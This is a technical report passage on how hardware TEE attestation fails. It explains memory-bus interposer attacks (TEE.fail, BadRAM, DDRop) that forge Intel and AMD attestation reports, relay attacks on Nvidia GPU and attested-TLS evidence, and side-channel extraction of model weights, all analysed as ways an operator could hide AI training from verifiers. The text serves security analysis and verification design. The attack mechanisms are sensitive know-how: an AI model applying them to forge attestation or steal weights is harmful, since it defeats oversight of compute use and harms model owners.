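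In October 2025 the same group extended the method to DDR5, the memory in current servers, and named the attack TEE.fail. Intel lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and the Xeon 6 as affected. The group tested the attack on fifth-generation Xeons and AMD's Zen 5.

An earlier study had put the cost of recording a memory bus at around $170,000, and companies that relied on TEEs often argued that such attacks needed expensive equipment and a controlled laboratory. Chuang and colleagues again spent less than $1,000. They bought outdated logic analysers, which record digital signals, and built the rest with only tweezers and simple soldering irons.

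They also needed control of the server's operating system. Intel requires at least eight memory modules for a machine to use SGX or TDX, which gives 16 channels on DDR5. The equipment could monitor only one, so the researchers had to steer the relevant data to that channel, make sure it reached memory instead of staying in the processor's caches, and control the enclave's timing. This would be much harder for a technician with physical access but no control of the software, but the operator of the 10,000 accelerators has both the access and the control.

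On Intel, the researchers targeted the Provisioning Certification Enclave, which holds the PCK, the key that certifies a machine's attestation keys. With the PCK, they could certify their own attestation keys and sign reports for SGX or TDX on any computer. The machine they took it from had the status UpToDate, Intel's highest rating. After Foreshadow and SGAxe, a verifier could protect itself by refusing older security versions, but doing so would not have excluded this machine.

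The team forged a TDX report with nonsensical measurements, and it still passed verification with the status UpToDate. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, they tried their forgeries on a non-production copy of BuilderNet and on a test network run by the company Automata. BuilderNet uses TDX to protect the assembly of transactions on the Ethereum blockchain and handles millions of dollars a month. A dishonest operator could have extracted its configuration secrets and traded ahead of its users without detection. The researchers also used forged TDX reports to pass Nvidia's attestation while running work without TEE protection.

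In another experiment, Chuang and colleagues attacked a node of the Secret Network blockchain, whose validators all share one master key. They recovered the node's private key directly from its enclave's memory traffic and used it to obtain the master key. The attack did not involve the attestation keys, so better protection for Intel's own enclaves would not have prevented it. Any program that handles a secret in a recognisable way is vulnerable to the same kind of attack.

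Earlier attacks on AMD's SEV had let a hypervisor compare a virtual machine's ciphertexts using software alone, so AMD added ciphertext hiding to Zen 5, which keeps the hypervisor from reading them. This doesn't stop an interposer, which reads the ciphertexts from the bus. The team still extracted ECDSA signing keys from OpenSSL's constant-time code inside a confidential virtual machine on a chip with ciphertext hiding available.

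As in *CounterSEVeillance*, these keys belonged to software in the virtual machine, so anyone who stole them could impersonate that machine. TEE.fail did not extract the VCEK, the key that signs AMD's attestation reports.

Schneier on Security calls TEE.fail a three-minute attack rather than a 15-minute one. Both figures presumably exclude the time needed to build the equipment and prepare the software. An operator with a building full of identical servers would have to do that work only once.

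### Giving one memory cell two addresses

An attacker who can change what the memory returns may not need a key. BadRAM, an attack made public in December 2024, did this against AMD's SEV-SNP with a memory module that reports a false size.

Each memory module has a small chip that stores its capacity, which the processor reads at start-up. If the stored value is 32 gigabytes but the module holds only 16, the processor uses addresses beyond the real capacity, and the module maps them onto cells it does have. A write to the address at 20 gigabytes, for example, ends up in the same cell as a write to the address at 4 gigabytes, which makes the two addresses aliases. SEV-SNP protects the first address from the hypervisor, but the hypervisor can reach the same cell through the second.

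The operator can use an alias to save an encrypted value and restore it later. *AMD’s trusted execution environment blown wide open by new BadRAM attack* describes how an attacker can use this to start a virtual machine with a back door and replace its measurement with that of an approved machine. The ciphertext is genuine, so it decrypts correctly, and the processor cannot check whether it is out of date. The Secure Processor then signs a report containing the approved measurement.

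De Meulemeester and Wilke (2025), in *BadRAM*, write that the attack costs about $10 in total and requires access to the memory module only once. In some cases, the attacker doesn't need physical access to the server. AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* includes attackers who have the highest software privileges on a machine with a non-compliant memory module, or who control the protection for firmware updates. AMD rated the flaw medium severity, at 5.3 out of 10.

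AMD responded with a start-up check for aliases, and Intel's SGX and TDX servers have one too. Battering RAM, published in autumn 2025, gets past these checks by switching the aliases on after start-up. It uses a DDR4 interposer that costs less than $50 and, unlike WireTap's, changes the signals that pass through it.

According to Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, the researchers could use this interposer to read and change the contents of SGX enclaves and to falsify attestation on SEV-SNP. SGX on Intel's servers encrypts all enclaves with the same key, so an operator can run their own enclave and use aliases to move ciphertext between it and the victim's enclave, where it still decrypts correctly. Intel acknowledges that this access could expose SGX attestation keys. On SEV-SNP, the operator can replace a measurement, as in BadRAM. In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, AMD announces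 no mitigations for this attack either.

### How dropped writes produce a false TDX report

DDR5 sends addresses to the memory in a different format, which makes Battering RAM's method impractical. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) showed that an attacker doesn't need aliases. Its interposer causes an error on the bus at a chosen moment and blocks the signal that should report it. The memory module discards the write and keeps the old data, and the processor continues as if the write had succeeded.

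The parts cost $159, excluding labour and development, when the researchers bought enough for ten sets. The board runs at the full speed of DDR5 and takes minutes to install. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports the researchers' claim that DDRop is the first active interposer attack on DDR5 and the first to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system. The researchers have released the designs and the attack code.

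The attack on TDX starts with page tables, which translate the addresses a virtual machine uses into locations in physical memory. An operator who could edit these tables could direct one virtual machine's memory requests into another's memory. TDX prevents this by having Intel's trusted firmware, the TDX module, manage the tables. The module stores them in ordinary memory, encrypted with the key of the virtual machine they belong to.

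When the TDX module creates a new page table, it fills it with empty entries. DDRop drops those writes, so the table keeps whatever the memory held before. The operator can arrange for the memory to hold false entries already encrypted with the right key, because the virtual machine is the operator's own. The processor decrypts them and uses them as the real table. The operator's virtual machine can then reach any location in the server's memory, and De Meulemeester and colleagues report that this step works every time.

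One of those locations holds the virtual machine's launch measurement. The processor encrypts that record with that virtual machine's key, so the operator can write an unencrypted value there and the processor will encrypt it correctly. The researchers replaced the measurement of a virtual machine they controlled with that of a legitimate one. When the machine requested an attestation report, the TDX module put the false measurement in it, and the report passed verification. The operator could run any software on that machine, including a training job, and present it as the approved inference server.

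TDX has an optional mode, cryptographic integrity, that attaches a message authentication code to data in memory. The default mode, logical integrity, is weaker and has no such code. Cryptographic integrity detects data written with another virtual machine's key, but it doesn't stop this forgery because the code doesn't show whether the data is current. The processor wrote both the old page-table entries and the new measurement with the right key, so both have valid codes.

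The stronger mode stops the attacks on other people's virtual machines. In the default mode, the researchers also switched a victim's virtual machine into debug mode. They couldn't choose the new value of the debug setting, because the victim's record uses a different key and whatever they wrote decrypted to random bits. But half of all random values switch debug mode on, so ten attempts would all fail only about once in a thousand times. After copying the memory, they restored the original ciphertext, and the victim's attestation status showed no change. The stronger mode would therefore help a tenant worried about a dishonest cloud company, but not a verifier worried about false reports from the owner.

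De Meulemeester and colleagues claim that DDRop can interfere with AMD's protected virtual machines, but not that it can forge their attestation reports. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* also describes the effect on SEV-SNP as more limited. This is probably because Intel and AMD protect page tables differently. The attack on TDX needs a protected table that the operator's virtual machine can fill in beforehand with its own key. SEV-SNP leaves the corresponding page tables to the hypervisor and checks memory accesses against the Reverse Map Table, which a virtual machine can't write to. Dropping a write to that table would preserve an old entry but wouldn't let the operator choose its contents.

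This doesn't make AMD's reports more reliable overall. *Mior* (2026) describes a third attack through the Infinity Fabric interconnect, after Fabricked and BREAKFAST. The attack sends the Secure Processor's memory requests to a device the attacker controls and forges valid SEV-SNP reports without an interposer.

### Stolen keys and falsified reports

WireTap and TEE.fail extract a key, while BadRAM and DDRop make the chip sign a false statement with a key that never leaves it. Battering RAM falsifies attestation reports on AMD, and on Intel it exposes enclave memory, which may include attestation keys.

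| Attack | What it obtained | Cost of parts | What it needed | What an inspector might find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | SGX attestation key | Under $1,000 | Interposer, control of the operating system, up to 45 minutes | A slow memory bus and attached equipment, but only during the attack |
| TEE.fail | Intel PCK; software keys in AMD virtual machines | Under $1,000 | Interposer, control of the operating system, minutes once prepared | The same |
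| BadRAM | False AMD reports | About $10 | One-time access to a module, control of the hypervisor | A module that reports the wrong size |
| Battering RAM | False AMD reports; access to SGX enclaves | Under $50 | Interposer, control of privileged software | The interposer, while it is in place |
| DDRop | False TDX reports; debug access in the default mode | $159 | A brief visit to fit the interposer, control of the hypervisor and the motherboard's firmware | The interposer, while it is in place |

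An inspector is more likely to catch an operator who uses DDRop than one who has stolen a key. Someone with a stolen key can remove the equipment, close the server and sign false reports elsewhere for as long as verifiers accept the key, so an inspector who arrives the next day would find an ordinary machine. DDRop's interposer has to be present when the operator starts the false virtual machine. On most servers, the operator can't remove it without switching the machine off, because a memory module has to come out too, and switching off ends the virtual machine.

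If each server in the data centre holds eight accelerators, the thousand accelerators needed for the hidden training run would occupy 125 servers. DDRop boards for all of them would cost about $20,000 in parts. If the false virtual machines ran for all 116 days of the run, the 125 interposers would stay in the servers throughout, and an unannounced inspection of a random sample would have a good chance of finding one. With TEE.fail, which takes 15 minutes per server, the operator could extract the keys from all 125 servers in about 31 hours and then remove the equipment.

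An inspector would have to open the servers, though. KU Leuven says that Battering RAM can be carried out without leaving a trace. Earlier DDR5 interposers had to slow the bus, which was one of the few signs someone might have noticed from outside, but DDRop removed that sign. In both kinds of attack, the attestation report looks normal. De Meulemeester and colleagues add that an interposer could also get into a server through supply-chain tampering, a rogue technician or a government order, so a server could contain one without its operator knowing.

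Most of these attacks are also easier than the voltage-fault attacks on AMD's Secure Processor. Shen and Qin observe that attacks on memory generally require a less capable attacker than fault injection does.

### What memory encryption would have to offer

To stop WireTap and TEE.fail, the processor would have to produce a new ciphertext with every write, even when the data and address stay the same. It could do this by mixing a fresh random number into each encryption. The processor needs the same number to decrypt the data. If it stores the number in memory next to the data, a dropped write leaves both the old number and the old data in place. They still match, so DDRop would still work.

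Message authentication codes have a similar limit, as the attack on TDX's stronger mode shows. To detect old data, the processor must compare what it reads with something the attacker can't roll back, so it must keep at least a small record on the chip. The integrity tree in early SGX did this with counters, which also made the ciphertexts vary. A design like that would address all five attacks. Addresses on the bus would still be visible, but constant-time code already keeps them from depending on secrets.

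Nobody has yet shown how to provide this for a terabyte of memory at a speed that customers would accept, and Chuang and colleagues call for more research. De Meulemeester and Wilke list strong cryptography among the principled countermeasures but note that Intel, AMD and Arm have abandoned it. Their alternative is to integrate the memory closely with the processor, which leaves no exposed slot for an interposer. Customers then can't add or replace memory, and less of it fits.

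Software can hide some of the repetition on existing processors. According to press coverage quoted by a reader on Schneier on Security, the TEE.fail researchers suggest storing a 64-bit counter, starting from a random value, beside each 64 bits of secret data. The counter and data together fill one 16-byte encryption block, so the ciphertext changes whenever the counter does. This doubles the memory needed for the protected data, and developers have to apply it to every program that handles a secret. The technique would make the TEE.fail attack harder but wouldn't provide freshness.

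Chuang and colleagues expect interposer attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future, because Intel has told them that microcode can't change the memory encryption engine on current processors. *TEE Anchor* likewise considers it unrealistic, as of 2026, to wait for a hardware fix. Some blockchain networks now use location checks and lists of approved processors to try to establish that a machine is somewhere its operator can't attach an interposer.

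## AI accelerators and the link between a report and a machine

The memory-bus attacks targeted server processors. In an AI data centre, these processors mostly feed work to accelerators, which can have their own attestation keys. Nvidia, whose graphics processors (GPUs) are the best-known accelerators, first offered confidential computing on its H100 generation. It publishes few technical details of the design, so *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs it from patents, open-source drivers and experiments on an H100 server.

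### How an Nvidia GPU attests

An Nvidia GPU needs a confidential virtual machine on the host processor to provide confidential computing. Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP protects that virtual machine, and the driver inside it sets up the GPU.

Nvidia burns a unique Device Identity Key into each GPU's fuses at manufacture. When the GPU starts, permanent code checks Nvidia's signature on the first piece of firmware, and each stage then checks the next. The GPU combines a fused secret with measurements of its firmware to derive a separate attestation key, and certifies this key with the Device Identity Key. Changing the firmware therefore changes the attestation key, much as Shen and Qin recommended for future AMD chips. However, an attacker who extracted the Device Identity Key could still certify any attestation key.

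To verify the GPU's report, software in the virtual machine first gets two certificates from the GPU and three from the driver, which form a chain to Nvidia's root key. It replaces the root certificate with its own copy in case the driver is compromised, and checks with an Nvidia service whether any certificate has been revoked. The GPU then supplies a signed report with 64 measurement records, which the software compares with reference values from Nvidia. If they match, the user can switch the GPU to its ready state.

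The driver and the GPU also agree on a shared secret and derive 44 keys from it to protect different kinds of traffic. Data crosses the PCIe connection between host and GPU, where the operator could read or alter it. The virtual machine therefore encrypts the data before placing it in a shared buffer, and the GPU decrypts it after copying it. Nvidia's newer Blackwell GPUs also encrypt the links between GPUs in a server, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

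A remote verifier needs reports from both the host and the GPU. Intel notes that customers used to need two separate attestation services to get them, and it now offers a combined service with Nvidia. The GPU's measurements describe its firmware and configuration. In the design that Gu and colleagues describe, nothing records which model the GPU loads or whether it is training. Only the host's report identifies the software that sends work to the GPU. A verifier checking for hidden training would therefore depend mainly on the host's attestation key, the kind of key that TEE.fail exposed on Intel servers.

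### Memory inside the package

The H100's high-bandwidth memory is in the same package as the processor, so there is no exposed slot for an interposer. An attacker would have to open the package and probe its internal connections to monitor this memory. Nvidia excludes such attacks from its threat model, and Gu and colleagues consider them difficult and likely to destroy the chip.

The package has to provide this protection because the GPU needs its code and data unencrypted in its memory while it works. An attacker who reached the connections could read the data directly, without having to recognise repeated ciphertexts.

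The host still uses ordinary memory modules, where the confidential virtual machine keeps its driver, the session keys it shares with the GPU, and any model on its way to the GPU. Gu and colleagues point out that compromising the virtual machine also undermines the GPU's protection. In-package memory therefore blocks the cheap attack on the GPU, but a bus attacker can still target the host.

### A genuine report from another computer

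TEE.fail extracted a key from an Intel processor and used it to forge the host's TDX report. It did not extract a key from any GPU.

Chuang and colleagues tested the forgery on dstack, a toolkit from Phala Network for running applications in TDX virtual machines. They took an Nvidia attestation from a different computer and presented it as their own. Two applications, one for hosting programming notebooks and one that provided an interface to a language model, passed Nvidia's attestation while running without any TEE protection. The Hacker News quoted the researchers as saying that extracted keys could be used to "compromise Nvidia's GPU Confidential Computing". This is true of the service a customer receives, but the GPU's own keys and firmware remained intact.

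The attack worked because the verifier relies on the host to connect the two reports. Normally, approved software in the virtual machine requests a report from the GPU it is using, and the host's report shows that this software is running. An attacker who can forge the host's report can skip that software, forward the verifier's challenge to a genuine GPU elsewhere, and attach that GPU's fresh report to the forgery. The challenge lets the verifier confirm that the GPU's report is new, but not which computer the GPU is in. Passing off one machine's valid evidence as another's is called a relay attack.

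The operator in the data centre example might not need a relay. With the keys of 125 servers, it could forge only the host reports that describe the software and leave all thousand GPUs in confidential mode, signing accurate reports about their firmware. Relaying would help the operator if the training GPUs had modified firmware or were in an undeclared building. Each GPU has its own identity certificate, so a verifier with a complete list could notice if one GPU's reports were used for two machines.

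A report has to be bound to the machine that does the work. *PRA-TLS* (2026) describes a way to check that two protected programs are on the same machine. Each program derives a secret key from its hardware, and the keys match only if both are on the same machine. The program that helps produce the evidence encrypts the verifier's challenge with its key, and the program that received the request tries to decrypt it with its own. If someone has relayed the request to another machine, the keys differ and decryption fails.

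That method assumes the owner can't extract the derived keys. It also relies on the program that checks the result, so it would not have stopped TEE.fail, where a forger could claim that the check had succeeded. To prevent this, the GPU itself would have to verify that it was working for the approved host.

### How much independent testing there has been

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have publicly extracted the attestation key of an Nvidia data-centre GPU by any method, and few researchers seem to have tried. Gu and colleagues note that recent academic work on Nvidia's system has focused on making it faster, and that its closed design makes outside analysis difficult.

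Their own study is the most detailed public analysis discussed here. They tried to read about 4.2 million locations in the GPU's control registers from the host. About 8 per cent returned a non-zero value in normal mode, but only 1,042 (0.02 per cent) did in confidential mode. However, there is no public documentation of what these registers do.

Gu and colleagues also examined six routes that data takes between the host and the GPU. On the route that carries management commands, the contents were encrypted but some of the accompanying metadata was not. An operator could see when the driver called the GPU, and might be able to repeat, skip or reorder commands. The timing of large memory transfers revealed something about their size. Signals confirming that the GPU had erased its memory were also unprotected. The researchers reported these problems to Nvidia. They couldn't fully analyse the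 route that carries models and users' data because it depends on closed-source software.

The study covered one H100 at a time and observed software and data transfers, but it didn't measure the power use or emissions of the processors that hold the GPU's keys. CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of CC* evaluated whether attestation could cover Intel TDX and H100 GPUs consistently on Google Cloud. A survey by Wang and Oswald, *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024), classifies known attacks on GPUs to identify weak points in protected designs. This work doesn't amount to the years of hostile testing that Intel's SGX has had.

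### Seven attempts to bind evidence to a connection

Relay attacks can also affect the connection between a verifier and an attested machine. Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that protects web traffic, begins with a handshake in which the two sides agree on secret keys. In attested TLS, the server also sends attestation evidence, which is supposed to show the client that the connection ends inside a TEE.

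In *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, Sardar, Moustafa and Aura found that attackers could divert such connections to the wrong machine. Both an Intel protocol that produces evidence before the handshake and a proposed standard that sends it during the handshake were vulnerable. In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) later corrected that weakness in their model and looked for remaining relay attacks.

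They used ProVerif, a program that checks whether a protocol's rules let an attacker break a stated guarantee. They tested seven ways of binding evidence to a connection during the handshake. These used two random numbers from the client, a value derived early in the handshake and the server's public key, alone or in combination. None of the seven stopped relaying. In July 2026, SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* described the problem mainly as diversion, although the seven tests concerned relays.

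To exploit CVE-2026-33697, an attacker first needs a temporary TLS key from the genuine server. Software in the virtual machine generates this key, which is separate from the attestation key. The TLS key might leak through a side channel or be predictable because of a faulty random number generator. Sardar and colleagues say these protocols fail in practice even without physical access, whereas *TEE Anchor* assumes conditions under which such a leak requires a physical attack. An owner under suspicion can use either route.

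Sardar and colleagues argue that the evidence must include a secret shared by the two ends of the connection. In a TLS handshake, each side picks a secret number and sends a public number calculated from it. In a small example, the public number is the remainder when 5 raised to the power of the secret number is divided by 23. Each side then raises the other's public number to the power of its own secret number and again takes the remainder after division by 23. Both get the same result, which is their shared secret.

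Suppose an attacker stands between a client and a genuine server:

| Connection | Secret numbers | Public numbers | Shared result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client and attacker | 6 and 15 | 8 and 19 | 2 |
| Attacker and server | 4 and 3 | 4 and 10 | 18 |

The attacker can forward the client's challenge to the server and return evidence that contains this challenge and the server's public key. With the stolen temporary key, the attacker can also sign the handshake as the server. But if the evidence had to include a hash of the shared result, the server would supply the hash of 18, while the client would expect the hash of 2 and reject the evidence. If the attacker passed the public numbers through unchanged, the client and server would get the same result, but the attacker could not compute it or read their traffic.

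The final keys for application data do not exist until late in the handshake, so Sardar and colleagues recommend attesting after the handshake. The proposed standard was withdrawn in July 2026, and the company Privasys switched to attesting after the handshake in September. According to Sardar and colleagues, Edgeless Systems' Contrast and Meta's private AI system were still vulnerable that month.

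*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) proposes another approach, TLSLatch, which puts a hash of the server's public number into the evidence. In the example, the evidence would contain the hash of 10, and a client that had received 19 would reject it. TLSLatch doesn't need a secret in the evidence, but trusted software must confirm that the public number belongs to a live connection on the attested machine.

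CVE-2026-33697 has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10, compared with 5.9 for Fabricked. Sardar and colleagues cite such scores as a sign that attested TLS is one of the weakest parts of confidential computing. The comparison is of limited use to a verifier because TEE.fail has no score. Anjuna, which has a commercial interest in the technology, argues in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* that the researchers broke a way of building the protocol rather than the hardware or attestation itself. That seems right, and it means software can fix the problem.

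Even a corrected protocol covers only one connection to one machine. The verifier in the example would still need evidence tied to the computation on all 10,000 accelerators, such as workload certificates.

### Recovering a model from a chip's emissions

A chip can leak both its keys and the model it runs. A developer under inspection may worry more about the model, because a rival that copied the weights could use them without paying for the training.

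Correlation analysis works on a model's weights much as it does on an AES key, except that the attacker predicts the result of a multiplication instead of a table lookup. For an input of 3, a weight of 5 gives 15, which has four ones in binary, while a weight of 4 gives 12, which has two. A model with slightly wrong weights may still work well, unlike a cryptographic key, which a small error makes useless.

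In 2019, Lejla Batina and colleagues used electromagnetic measurements to recover the structure and weights of small neural networks running on microcontrollers. In a later attack called BarraCUDA, Péter Horváth, Łukasz Chmielewski and colleagues used correlation analysis of emissions to recover weights from image-recognition networks on Nvidia's Jetson boards, which contain small GPUs for devices such as robots and cameras. TPUXtract recovered the structure of networks, but not their weights, from Google's Edge TPU, a small accelerator for similar devices.

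These devices are much less powerful than a data-centre GPU. The original Jetson Nano has a single processing block with 128 cores and draws about 10 watts. An H100 can have 132 such blocks and draw 700 watts. Image networks on small boards typically have millions of weights, whereas large language models have hundreds of billions, spread over several GPUs.

The number of traces an attack needs rises with the noise power. An attack that took a million traces on one block might therefore take more than a hundred million on an H100 if the other 131 blocks acted as noise of similar strength. A model generating 50 words a second, with one trace per word, would supply a hundred million traces in about 23 days. This rough illustration does not account for the GPU processing many queries together, which would make the signals harder to separate, or for the possibility of placing a coil over one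 part of the chip, which would make them easier to separate. No published attack appears to have recovered a large language model's weights from a data-centre GPU's emissions.

Other attacks could require less precise measurement. Gu and colleagues cite earlier attacks that reconstructed models by recording memory and PCIe traffic. They say that encrypting both connections makes this harder, but deterministic memory encryption can still expose patterns in the ciphertext. HyperTheft, published in 2024, used such patterns to extract model weights.

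### Why a developer may refuse verification hardware

The verifier's equipment could give a model thief unusually good access. A power sensor could remain beside the chips for years. If the verifier can also submit queries, it knows the inputs that correlation analysis requires. A device that records traffic between accelerators might capture parts of the model directly. Encrypting that traffic would protect the developer, but the device could then check the work only if it had the keys.

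Baker and colleagues therefore treat confidentiality as a requirement for verification and want to protect models, data and code from theft. Both sides would vet the monitoring devices and limit what they could do. Similarly, Gloria Z notes that auditors need to inspect software without learning the developer's proprietary techniques. A developer could also insist that a power sensor release only hourly totals, but would still have to trust that the sensor kept no detailed recordings.

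Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can treat a lack of cooperation as a sign of a violation. An AI developer that has obeyed every rule, however, may refuse equipment if it cannot check whether the equipment could copy its model. The verifier could not easily tell this developer from one that is hiding a training run.

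## Testing chips for leakage and reducing it

A verifier who relies on a chip's key and a developer who wants to protect its model both need to know how much the chip leaks. A laboratory can try to extract the key, but this takes skilled people and covers only the attacks they think of. *A testing methodology for side-channel resistance validation* (Goodwill, Jun and colleagues, 2015; first presented at a workshop in 2011) describes a quicker test, which looks for any statistical sign that sensitive data affect the measurements. A chip can fail this test even if nobody knows how to use the leak to recover the key.

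### The fixed-versus-random test

The laboratory records the chip's power use while it encrypts one fixed input many times and random inputs many times, always with the same key. It mixes the two kinds of run so that a slow change, such as the chip warming up, affects both alike. If the power doesn't depend on the data, the two groups have nearly the same average at every moment of the trace. Welch's t compares the gap between the averages with the gap that chance would produce:

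t = (x̄₁ − x̄₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here x̄ is a group's average at one moment, s² is its variance (a measure of spread) and n is its number of traces. Suppose five readings with the fixed input are 11, 12, 13, 14 and 15, and five with random inputs are 9, 10, 11, 12 and 13. The averages are 13 and 11, and both variances are 2.5, so t = 2/√(0.5 + 0.5) = 2. With 50 readings in each group and the same averages and variances, t = 2/√(0.05 + 0.05) ≈ 6.3.

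In Jun and Rohatgi's (2013) test, a chip fails if t goes beyond ±4.5 at the same moment in two independent sets of traces. In the example, the chip would pass with five readings and fail with 50, although it leaks equally in both cases.

The second set of traces guards against false alarms. With enough traces, a chip that doesn't leak has about a 7 in a million chance of exceeding the 4.5 threshold at any one point. But a trace may have 5,000 points, which raises the chance of at least one false alarm to about 3 per cent. A false alarm is very unlikely to recur at the same point in the second set.

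Testers don't need to know the latest attacks, and a failed test shows designers where to look for the leak. Goodwill and colleagues tried the method on three AES implementations and got repeatable results within their goal of six hours. Jaffe, Rohatgi and Witteman (2015) adapted it to RSA in *Efficient side-channel testing for public key algorithms* and needed less than 24 hours for each of two devices.

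### What a pass leaves open

A pass means that the laboratory found no difference with the traces it collected. Whitnall and Oswald, in *A Critical Analysis of ISO 17825*, stress that such a test can't prove there is no leak, and they use a standard formula to show how small a leak it could have caught. Let d be the gap between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, the square root of the variance. With a threshold of 4.5 and an 80 per cent chance of detection, the formula gives

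N = 4 · (4.5 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 114/d²

where N is the total number of traces. A leak with d = 0.1 needs about 11,400 traces, and one with d = 0.01 needs 1.14 million. A laboratory that stopped at 200,000 would probably miss the smaller leak. If an attacker could sort traces by a secret bit and get the same gap, the trace-count formula for correlation attacks also gives about 1.1 million. A chip that encrypts a hundred times a second would supply these in about three hours.

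The basic test also compares only average measurements, at each point in time separately, so it misses leaks that appear only when an attacker combines measurements from several points. A failure may be harmless, because the chip has to load its public input, which differs by design between the fixed and random runs. Testers may therefore examine only the middle of the calculation.

ECDSA signatures are also difficult to test because each one uses a new random nonce k. If the laboratory varies only the message, both groups of measurements contain random nonces. A leak of k then affects both groups equally, so comparing them does not reveal it. Goodwill and colleagues therefore require a test device that is identical to the product except that the laboratory can set or learn such random values.

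### ISO/IEC 17825 and FIPS 140-3

ISO/IEC 19790 defines four security levels for cryptographic modules, and its companion standard, ISO/IEC 17825, specifies the leakage tests for levels 3 and 4. According to Whitnall and Oswald, the 2016 edition of ISO/IEC 17825 used only the t-test to judge whether symmetric ciphers such as AES resist differential power analysis. It specified 10,000 traces and at most 6 hours of recording per test at level 3, and 100,000 traces and at most 24 hours at level 4. Whitnall and Oswald read these trace counts as applying to fixed and random inputs separately, so level 4 provides 200,000 traces in all, well short of 1.14 million.

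They also found that the 2016 edition made the original method worse by allowing a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm at each point, compared with about 0.001 per cent under the original threshold. With 5,000 independent points, a chip with no leak would fail almost every time, even with the repeat.

ISO/IEC (2024) published a second edition in January 2024 with updated methods. The new edition still aims for "push-button" testing at moderate cost, done at the module's defined boundary. An owner can ignore that boundary, as Lomne and Roche did when they dissolved part of the Titan's package with acid.

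FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, takes its requirements from ISO/IEC 19790, but NIST, the US standards institute, initially approved no leakage tests for it. A FIPS 140-3 certificate doesn't by itself show that anyone looked for leakage, so an assessor should check the module's published security policy.

### How the Common Criteria rate attacks

Common Criteria evaluators test a product by attacking it. In the scheme that European laboratories use for smart cards and similar chips, they give each successful attack points for the time, skill, knowledge of the design, access to samples and equipment it needs. They score finding the attack separately from repeating it, then add the two scores. The highest level of vulnerability testing, AVA_VAN.5, requires every practical attack to score at least 31, and the attack on the Titan scored 27.

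Whitnall and Oswald note that an industry group decides which attacks evaluators must try and doesn't publish the list. They consider the approach unsustainable as the number of known attacks grows.

The total score can also mislead a verifier. An attack that takes months to develop but minutes to repeat may score high because of the development time. A thief with one stolen card must do all that work to get one key, whereas a data centre operator could reuse it on a thousand accelerators. The verifier should therefore ask for the score for repeating the attack, and should give little weight to points for design secrecy if the operator's government could obtain the design.

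### EUCLEAK and the 80 evaluations

*EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) extracted ECDSA keys from Infineon's secure elements. The flaw was in how Infineon's library computed k⁻¹, the inverse of the nonce. It used the extended Euclidean algorithm, which divides repeatedly and keeps the remainder each time. The number of divisions depends on the input. Inverting 9 modulo 19 takes two (19 = 2·9 + 1, then 9 = 9·1), while inverting 12 takes five. The time each division took also varied with the numbers involved, and Roche could see these differences in the chip's electromagnetic emissions.

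As a precaution, Infineon's library multiplied k by a random number m before the inversion and corrected the result afterwards, so Roche recovered the product k·m. But m was only 32 bits long, so it had about 4.3 billion possible values, few enough for a computer to search.

In the small example with n = 19, suppose the product is 15 and m can only be 1, 2 or 3. Then k must be 15, 17 or 5, and the attacker can test all three against the public key. If m could be any number from 1 to 18, any k from 1 to 18 would be possible. Infineon chose this remedy, making m as long as the curve's order n.

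Roche needed only a few minutes of measurement on a YubiKey 5Ci, a login device like the Titan. He had to open its plastic case but not the chip's package. The later calculation took about 24 hours, which he thinks more engineering could cut to less than an hour. The basic equipment cost about €10,000. He also used an oscilloscope that added about €30,000, though he is confident the cheaper one in the basic setup would have been enough. Developing the attack took two years, with long pauses. As with the Titan, Roche practised on a smart card with a similar chip that accepted his own keys.

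Roche estimates that the flaw existed for more than 14 years and went unnoticed in about 80 Common Criteria evaluations. His conference slides, *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2025), give counts that total 77 certification reports and 27 maintenance reports on 18 chips, so 80 is a fair rounding of the certification reports. However, his abstract calls all the evaluations "highest-level", while the main text says the TPM evaluations were at AVA_VAN.4, one level lower. Many reports renewed earlier certificates for the same chip, so the count doesn't represent 80 fresh examinations of the code. Roche extracted keys from only two products, the smart card and the YubiKey, but he showed that the same leak was present on two newer Infineon chips, including a TPM.

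The laboratories don't publish their full reports, so outsiders can't tell why they missed the flaw. In 2019 Moghimi and colleagues noticed that the signing time of Infineon's TPM varied, but saw no way to exploit it. A fixed-versus-random test would probably have missed the flaw too, even if the tester controlled the nonce k. The chip multiplies k by a fresh random m before inverting it, so the number being inverted looks random whether or not k is fixed, and both groups of traces have similar averages. Roche succeeded by working out the whole number being inverted from the details of individual traces.

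Infineon confirmed in July 2024 that it had a working fix and later obtained new certificates. It offered NinjaLab a corrected chip, but NinjaLab declined because it could hardly check the fix without the source code. Roche's slides list corrected library versions for the newer chip families but none for the oldest. The maker of the YubiKey switched to its own library, but owners can't update the firmware of devices already sold. GCVE's *FKIE_CVE-2024-45678* (2024) also lists older versions of the YubiHSM 2 as vulnerable. The YubiHSM 2 is a small hardware security module, the kind of device an authority might use to guard the keys that sign chip licences.

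### What to ask for beyond a certificate

A certificate covers specific versions of a chip and its software. The verifier should check that the deployed product uses those versions and that the evaluation covered the code that signs with the attestation key. Infineon's cryptographic library, for example, was an optional addition to the chip.

The verifier also needs to know how many traces the laboratory collected in its test, the smallest leak those traces could have revealed, and whether the laboratory could control the nonce. An owner who makes a chip sign a hundred times a second for the 116 days of the hidden training run would collect about a billion traces. A test with 100,000 traces is weak evidence that the chip would resist such an owner, unless the chip itself limits the number of signatures.

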